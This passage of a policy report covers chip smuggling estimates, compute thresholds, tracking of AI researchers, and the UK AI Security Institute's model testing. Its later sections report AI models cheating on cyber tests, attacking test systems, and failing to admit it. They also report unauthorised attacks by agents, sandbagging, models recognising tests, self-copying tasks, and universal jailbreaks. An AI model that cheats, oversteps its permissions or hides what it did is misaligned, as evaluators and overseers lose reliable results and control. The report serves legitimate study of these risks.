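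The estimates differ mainly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk and Epoch have fairly close chip counts, at 378,000 and 466,000 respectively, but Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models such as Nvidia's B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

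Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch took its estimates of dealers partly from CNAS. Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on chips at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, which makes totals in the hundreds of thousands plausible. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Tracing of this kind can help prosecutors, but it covers too little of the trade to establish a total.

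ChinaTalk also added up all the compute available to Chinese companies:

| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
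| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A colleague's separate estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models would need for training and use, was also about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is about 14 per cent of ChinaTalk's world figure of 20 million, compared with about 10 per cent in Epoch's customs-based estimate for China. Leaving out the chips abroad removes most of the difference, since the remaining 1.8 million would be about 9 per cent of the world figure.

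The largest item in the table, computing power rented abroad, is also the least certain. Chinese companies can legally rent many chips abroad that they could not legally import. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. The American government could find out by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

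Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents can also understate how useful a chip is. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models. A government that wants to know how widely China can use AI should therefore measure memory as well as arithmetic speed.

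### Why compute says less about capability than it did

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, less than half the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

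Reinforcement learning makes the first formula less useful. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model generates ten tokens for each one it learns from, training takes 26 operations per parameter for each token it learns from, compared with six in ordinary training. Outsiders who know only the size of the model and its original training data would miss all the computation used in reinforcement learning. A reporting rule can cover it, and the American proposal explicitly counted reinforcement learning as training.

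Reporting rules have not covered the compute that companies spend on running a finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on this use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that companies were already spending about four times as much compute on running models as on training them. It proposes a combined measure:

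capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute spent running the model)

The weights a and b represent how much each kind of compute contributes. Officials would have to estimate them from test results and revise them as methods changed. The same model would also get a different score depending on how long a user let it run. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for setting a legal threshold that a company must apply before release.

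Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. These methods may help explain why analysts cited by Negele and colleagues put Chinese models only three to six months behind American ones in 2025, despite China's much smaller stock of chips.

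Companies could also spread one training run over many sites. *The Closing Window* warns that a dangerous model might then come from clusters too small for anyone to monitor. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for the data transfers that such training produces. A capable adversary might disguise the transfers, and monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive. The 2024 American proposal would have partly addressed this, since its training threshold applied wherever the run took place. But it would have relied on companies to report honestly, because satellite analysts tend to miss small sites.

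### What a shortage of chips still prevents

The usual reply is that compute still limits what anyone can do at scale. Companies with many chips can also use efficient methods to train stronger models or run more experiments. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers more than leaders. Training spread over ten sites needs as many chips as training at one site, and at least as much electricity. *Beyond Training* accepts a version of this argument and recommends keeping training thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination.

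The argument is convincing for a country's total stock of chips, but less so for the size of a single training run. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning use the same chips as ordinary training, so as developers devote more compute to them, importance shifts from the compute used in the original run to the total stock.

Chips also limit how many copies of a model can work at once. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example ran this model at 10 per cent utilisation, it could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. A country that stole the model but had a tenth as many chips could run about 100,000 copies, which would limit how much research or office work the model could do there. A criminal group that wants help with one cyberattack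 may need only a few copies, so counting chips would give no warning of the attack.

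## Researchers: where they train, work and move

In the 1940s, American analysts tracked German scientists to learn where the Soviets were making uranium metal. Governments that track AI researchers today get most of their evidence from the names on research papers.

Interest in China's researchers grew after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on reasoning tests. The United States had concentrated on limiting China's supply of chips and knew much less about its researchers.

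### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the authors of DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. The papers listed 223 people. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a free database that groups papers by author and records the institutions each author has given as an address. They found profiles for 211 people and a history of institutions for 201:

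- 111 (55 per cent) had only ever had Chinese addresses.
- 49 (24 per cent) had at some point had an American address, 31 of them for just one year.
- 171 had a Chinese institution as their latest address, and 15 had an American one.

Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States can no longer assume that the best researchers will want to come and stay. Most of those with American experience had gone back to China, and more than half of the authors had apparently never needed to leave. Export controls on chips address neither problem, so Zegart and Johnston urged the government to compete harder for foreign researchers and improve science teaching in American schools. According to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, they also warned that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed up China's own training of researchers.

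Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two more papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known histories, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only Chinese addresses, and 80 had an American one. The team had grown by 60 per cent, but the share who had never worked or studied abroad had barely changed. Of those who had worked or studied abroad, 70 per cent ended up in China, and those who spent longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there.

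The finding that DeepSeek relies mainly on people trained in China is probably right, but some of the individual histories look wrong, probably because OpenAlex merged people who share a name. The latest American affiliations include a children's hospital and a drug company, which are unlikely employers for people building language models. Minghua Zhang, one of the most influential researchers in the study, is listed as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a climate scientist of that name has long worked. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although published accounts place his studies and career in China.

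Such mistakes are common because Chinese names lose their distinguishing characters when written in Latin letters. Zhao and Chen (2025) checked OpenAlex against verified lists of papers and found that it often credited authors with other people's work (*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*). One author record, for "Zhang Zhiguo", listed three unrelated sets of institutions. In the OpenAlex user forum discussion *Significant errors in author information*, someone told a team that relied on author records that it was "right not to trust the data".

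These errors could bias the main result in either direction. Merging the records of people who share a name gives some of them foreign addresses they never had. But a student who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything will appear never to have left China.

Citation counts are distorted more, because a merged profile combines everyone's citations. Zegart and Johnston used citation counts to reject the popular view that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. But the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, fewer than the 338 for authors listed on OpenAI's o1 model. DeepSeek had the higher median only when they compared its 31 most regular authors, whose median was 501, with OpenAI's whole list.

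DeepSeek's first paper, which listed 86 authors, appeared a year before R1. Anyone could have traced their backgrounds then and found a large team trained mostly in China, but that would not have shown how good the team's next model would be. The study that traced them came out three months after R1.

### Counting moves

Most talent trackers use education histories instead of addresses. The method has four steps:

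1. Choose a set of papers, usually from a selective conference, and take all their authors or a random sample.
2. Find each author's CV and record the country of the first degree, the graduate school and the present employer.
3. Count a move whenever the country changes from one stage to the next.
4. Repeat the exercise later, either with new papers or by looking up the same people again.

Researchers seldom publish their nationality, so trackers normally treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin. An invented example of 20 authors shows how much depends on this choice:

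| Number of authors | Nationality | First degree | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chinese | China | China |
| 4 | Chinese | China | United States |
| 3 | American | China | United States |
| 1 | Chinese | United States | United States |
| 5 | American | United States | United States |
| 2 | German | Germany | Germany |

China's share is 50 per cent by nationality, 60 per cent by first degree and 25 per cent by employer. If five of these authors (one from the second row and four from the fifth) worked at an American company that stopped publishing, China's share of the remaining 15 would rise to 60, 73 and 33 per cent, although nobody had moved.

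The best-known tracker came from MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from 2025. The 38 per cent figure in the table's last row comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

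| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a first degree there | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| First degree in China, among those working in the United States | 27% | 38% | 35% |

The American share has almost halved, but the conference grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 5,290 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, about twice as many worked in the United States in 2025 as in 2019, and more than twelve times as many worked in China. China has therefore gained mainly by adding researchers rather than taking them from the United States.

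In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were then working or studying in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Even with retention this high, a country can fall behind if fewer new researchers arrive.

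Six years may be too short to show who will eventually return to China. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which follows 10,969 researchers by the year of their doctorate, finds that those who return tend to do so after seven to ten years. Some of the 87 were still students in 2019.

### Who is still coming to America

According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that publishes the AI Index, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. These figures imply that about half of the fall happened in the last year. For every 100 scholars who moved in 2017, about 55 moved the year before last and 11 moved last year.

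Part of that drop may reflect delays in the data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. A recent move may not show up until the researcher publishes from a new address. Departures from the United States have also fallen, which would fit either delayed records or a real decline in movement. Fortune (2026) noted that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

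Wider definitions of AI talent give a more favourable picture. The consultancy BCG (2025) estimated that the United States gained 32,000 foreign AI workers over three years, about 7 per cent of its AI workforce. Many of them would never publish at NeurIPS, but a country needs people to apply AI as well as to invent it.

Some European countries have many AI researchers for their size. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. Switzerland has 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. The Zeki data exclude people working in China, so they are of little use for measuring movement between China and Europe.

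### Travel bans, job changes and visas

In February 2025, weeks after R1's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Two weeks later The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These reports indicated that China had begun to treat its researchers as a strategic asset. They also make later retention figures harder to interpret, because the figures don't distinguish researchers who can't leave from those who prefer to stay.

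News of hiring and departures can come much earlier than news of a model. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left America, founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company's Kimi models later became among the world's strongest open-weight models. A government that noticed Yang's return would have had perhaps two years' warning, but would have had to guess which of many new companies would succeed.

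Later moves showed which companies were competing for which researchers. The Economist reports that in mid-2025 a leaked list of the researchers in Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory described half of them as coming from China. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist that December. Luo Fuli, one of DeepSeek's 31 most regular authors, went to Xiaomi, a move that national figures don't count because it crossed no border. In April 2026 Fortune cited a report that DeepSeek had plenty of cash but was seeking outside investment, mainly to stop rivals from poaching its researchers. DeepSeek's reports on R1 and the earlier V3 model put an asterisk beside the names of contributors who had already left.

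Visa records are official and fairly prompt. American trade officials counted 19 per cent fewer foreign students arriving in August 2025 than a year earlier, a drop that would take much longer to appear in publication records. But the count covers every subject, so it gives little idea of how many fewer came to study AI. The Labor Department also publishes employers' applications to hire foreign specialists, with job titles and salaries. These can show that a company is expanding its AI team, though an application does not mean that anyone was hired.

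Visa refusals also affect where researchers go. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that supported China's military, and by that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. MIT Technology Review (2024) described reports of students being questioned or turned away at the border and said this treatment might have kept AI specialists out. A tracker based on papers would show their absence only years later.

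### What a headcount misses

Counting authors becomes less reliable as companies publish less. According to Stanford HAI, industry contributed to 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while its share of notable new models kept growing. When American companies publish less, China's share of authors rises even if no researchers move. The Economist says Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, which also raises China's share.

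Lists of contributors to particular models offer a partial check on the data about conference authors. The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Among America-based NeurIPS authors, 35 per cent had a first degree from one. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the GPT-5 list includes marketing and design staff, but the gap is still a good reason not to assume that conference authors resemble the people who build frontier models.

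A larger number of researchers does not necessarily mean better research. Nearly half of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 people who labelled data and 17 from business and compliance. Even if only ten researchers in 100 return home, the loss can be large if one of them founds a company like Moonshot.

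The Economist projects that China could have twice as many top researchers as America by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. That ratio would be a much weaker guide to who leads in AI than it would have been in 2019, because AI systems now do part of the research, and a team's output increasingly depends on how much computing power it can give those systems.

### The case against tracking individuals

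Governments can misuse data about researchers, as the United States did in its China Initiative. The Justice Department launched the programme in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants by December 2021. Nearly nine in ten were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

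Few of these cases concerned AI, but they harmed many more people than the defendants. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. More recently, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. Such treatment can drive away the people a government is worried about losing. The Quincy Institute (2026), which favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that the United States has gained more from educational exchange with China than the usual focus on security risks suggests.

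Errors in the data make individual tracking worse. Universities and funding bodies now screen researchers for links to organisations on government watch lists, often using publication databases. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that its staff found and removed 6,191 false links to 192 listed organisations. One connected a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese entity under American export restrictions because both names contained "System Equipment". The false links were only about 0.25 per cent of the records checked, but a single one can delay a grant or start an investigation.

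In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Defenders of closer monitoring can cite thefts like this one, but investigators did not need a register of Chinese scientists to find the evidence against Ding, which was that he had copied confidential files.

For most policy questions, aggregate figures are enough. CSET found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years, a figure that can inform visa policy without identifying anyone. Zegart and Johnston named dozens of DeepSeek's authors and described their careers, some of which probably belong to other people. A statistical agency could trace careers more accurately by linking degree, visa and employment records under confidentiality rules. It could publish only aggregate figures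 and withhold those for any group so small that its members could be identified.

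## Britain's AI Security Institute and the measurement of capability

Officials who want to know what a finished model can do, rather than who could build one, have to test it themselves or trust the company's own tests. In November 2023, Britain set up AISI to do this testing.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. He later announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. It grew out of a government taskforce that had started in 2023 with £100 million.

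### Staff, money and access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Updates on AISI's work* records 23 new researchers by February 2024 and a technical team of more than 30 by May. Negele and colleagues' later estimate of at least 300 people also covers AI policy staff in the parent department, so the institute itself is smaller. In October 2026 the government announced more money for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's share was £120 million, or about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The increase alone exceeds the roughly $135 million Britain committed in 2024.

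The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. Two years later, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* still urged the government to keep that promise. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

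Companies voluntarily let the AI Security Institute (AISI) send prompts to models on their servers, in some cases before release. AISI can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so its testers can see what the underlying model can do. But it often cannot fine-tune a model, and it did not have full access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

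A company can also withhold a model from the institute. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had done so with its latest model. The Cabinet Office's reply did not deny this. It said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was already concerned by suggestions that some developers had refused AISI access to unreleased models, and it wanted the government to name them.

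### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years AISI kept most of its results inside government. It announced in February 2024 that it would publish only a selection and leave out commercially confidential or national security material. It made some exceptions, such as the tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it published with its American counterpart late that year. Its reliance on voluntary access probably encouraged this caution, because a company would be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if it expected a public ranking.

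The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of trends across its tests. It draws on more than 30 systems, the most recent of them from October 2025. AISI did not name the models or describe its most dangerous tests in detail. These are some of the main findings:

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% solved in late 2023 | 50% |
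| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% solved in late 2023 | over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts with doctorates in 2022 | up to 60% above them |
| Advice on laboratory experiments that have gone wrong | first model above experts in mid-2024 | almost 90% above them |
| 11 tasks related to a model copying itself to other computers | under 5% solved in early 2023 | over 60% for the two best models |
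| Expert effort needed to get round safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI made its biology questions deliberately hard. Experts with doctorates scored only 38 per cent, so a model whose score was 60 per cent higher than theirs got about 61 per cent. The figures on self-copying come from simplified tasks. Models were better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

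One study measured what people could do with a model's help, which is closer to what a government needs to know. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent with the model. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol to recover the virus.

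AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Such a jailbreak gets round a system's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Better-defended models took longer to break. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and protection depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into it.

### Measuring ability in expert working time

Scores such as "50 per cent of apprentice-level tasks" are hard to extrapolate, because they cannot go above 100. AISI therefore also uses time horizons, a method it took from METR. AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes how it applies the method to a collection of narrow cyber tasks. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The analysts work in four steps:

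1. They give every task a length, which is the time a human cyber expert would need. For over a third of the tasks they timed experts doing the work. For the rest they used experts' estimates.
2. They run each model on the tasks and stop it after 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. They fit a curve to the successes and failures and read off the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.
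4. They plot this figure for the best models at each date and fit an exponential curve through the points.

The curve in the third step is logistic. In its simplest form it can be written like this:

odds of success = (50 per cent horizon ÷ task length)ᵇ

The exponent b represents how fast a model's reliability falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task. Its odds of completing a 15-minute task are 60 ÷ 15, or 4 to 1, a success rate of 80 per cent. The model therefore has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, so horizons are comparable only when they use the same threshold.

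AISI estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 16 minutes are the time an expert would need, not the time the model takes, and the estimate applies only to tasks like those in the collection, attempted under the 2.5-million-token limit. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people a long time, so the horizon is a poor guide to whether a model can do any single task.

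The exponential curve in the fourth step gives a doubling time, which converts into yearly growth:

growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Starting from 16 minutes, a model would reach just over two hours after two years at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one.

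The later estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The trend in the December report went back to 2023, so part of the apparent acceleration between the two estimates comes from leaving out the slower early years. Progress had still sped up, but over a longer period than the three months between the estimates.

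The AI Security Institute checked whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model. When it left out models one at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. This agreement is useful because METR used different tasks and a slightly different selection of models. However, both organisations measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so a flaw in that approach would affect both estimates.

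### When the tasks became too easy

Two models tested in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend had implied. They also exposed the limits of the test, which has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once the testers removed the token limit.

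Analysts estimate a model's horizon by finding the task length at which it starts to fail. If it hardly ever fails, many different curves fit the results equally well, and analysts cannot tell how fast its reliability falls as tasks get longer. The upper limits on these two models' possible horizons were therefore very high. Six tasks are also a very small sample. A model that could solve 60 per cent of all tasks of this length would have nearly a 5 per cent chance of solving six chosen at random (0.6⁶ = 0.047). AISI did not know whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an exception.

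Another set of tests came closer to a real attack. In a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, the model has to complete a long chain of steps in the right order. In December 2025 AISI reported that models mostly failed after the first stage of such an exercise. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's ranges:

| Range | Mythos Preview (newer version) | GPT-5.5 |
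|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts | not solved |

An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had not solved Cooling Tower, so a government that tests a model only once, before release, can miss a substantial improvement in the same product a few weeks later. Both test networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A real company would have security staff and software to stop it, and AISI has begun adding such defences to its ranges.

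### How much computing power to allow

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models from different years comparable, but it hides part of what the newer ones can do. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that about 8 per cent of the cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more, and that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

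The researchers compared the length of each task with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it. The relationship was roughly this:

tokens needed ∝ (human working time)ᶜ, with c between 0.7 and 1.0

A task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit stops models on the longest tasks first.

At the frontier, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated 80 per cent horizon from about two hours to about 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would otherwise take 13 months to gain as much. The upper figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI had reported in May, which was 12 hours. But the horizon of a recent model rose similarly, from around 40 minutes to around four hours, and both of those figures are well within the range of the tasks.

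Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the token limit affects the trend as well. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower limit was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one, or about 17-fold growth a year instead of sixfold.

The effect is weaker where a model cannot check its own work. Models can run a program or try an attack and see whether it succeeds, but on a test of medical conversations their scores stopped rising within the usual budget. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of individual tasks, even as their average scores improved.

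No single token limit suits every purpose. A criminal who attacks thousands of small firms may use few tokens on each, while a hostile state could use hundreds of millions on one important target. AISI now tests models at several budgets and wants evaluators to publish the whole curve of performance against budget. That is the right response, although officials who want one number for a briefing will find a curve harder to use. Results also depend on the software around the model. In work for the 2025 report, AISI spent two weeks improving that software for one model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

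By late October 2026 AISI had not posted a newer doubling time on its blog. Its posts since the summer are mostly about what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, do without permission. In September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software that other programs depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it tested whether developers can make a biological AI model safer by removing dangerous data before training. The method worked, but further training could undo its effect.

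### Cheating, underperformance and models that recognise tests

A test result is only useful if the model did the task as the testers intended. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. Researchers used another language model to search records of cyber tests for cheating, and found that all five models they examined had tried it. Some searched the internet for answers, while others attacked the computer running the test. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so training methods probably matter more than ability.

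In one case the testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI has tightened its security further since July 2026, when agents in another of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

Undetected cheating would inflate a model's time horizon. If a model honestly completed 75 per cent of tasks of a certain length and cheated successfully on a fifth of the rest, its recorded success rate at that length would be 80 per cent. The AI Security Institute says its staff read through the records of all published capability tests for this reason, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected them. Asking the models would not be enough, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. They described it as wrong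 less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

Reading the records can also show where a test underestimates a model, since a software fault may stop a capable model from finishing a task. The AI Security Institute gives this as one reason for not relying on pass rates alone. But careful reading takes time, and testers may have only days before a company releases a model. Errors in testing can be serious. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheating significantly affected the results.

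A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. To see whether they did it unprompted, AISI ran an automated check on more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming. If the records were independent and the check never missed a case, that result would put the true rate below about one in 900 with 95 per cent confidence. The second condition is doubtful because the check could find only intentions a model had written down, and AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task.

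In a few of the 2,700 records, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. Testers can try to hide the signs of a test, but an AISI experiment in April 2026 suggests that this is hard. Its engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and took precautions against leaks. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

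The token limit probably affects the published cyber horizons more than cheating does, because AISI looks for cheating but caps the tokens deliberately. The figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what models can do in these tests. However, they could easily overstate how well the same models would do against a defended company.

### Who used the results

The government published the Trends Report to inform decisions, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the Trends Report was not meant to recommend policies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists recipients of AISI's findings, including AI companies, national security officials and foreign partners, but gives no example of a decision that the findings changed.

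A better example came in April 2026, after AISI found Mythos Preview substantially more capable of cyberattack than any model it had tested before. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that new models could do work that had once required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the letter to AISI's findings and notes that Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, published his own warning at the same time. The NCSC later issued advice on using AI models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

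This warning was early enough to be useful. Anthropic still controlled who could use Mythos Preview, and AISI estimated that summer that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Businesses therefore had perhaps that long before anyone could download a comparable model. The letters are good evidence that officials acted on a test result, but they don't show whether businesses improved their defences.

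AISI also has a direct route to the prime minister. In September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

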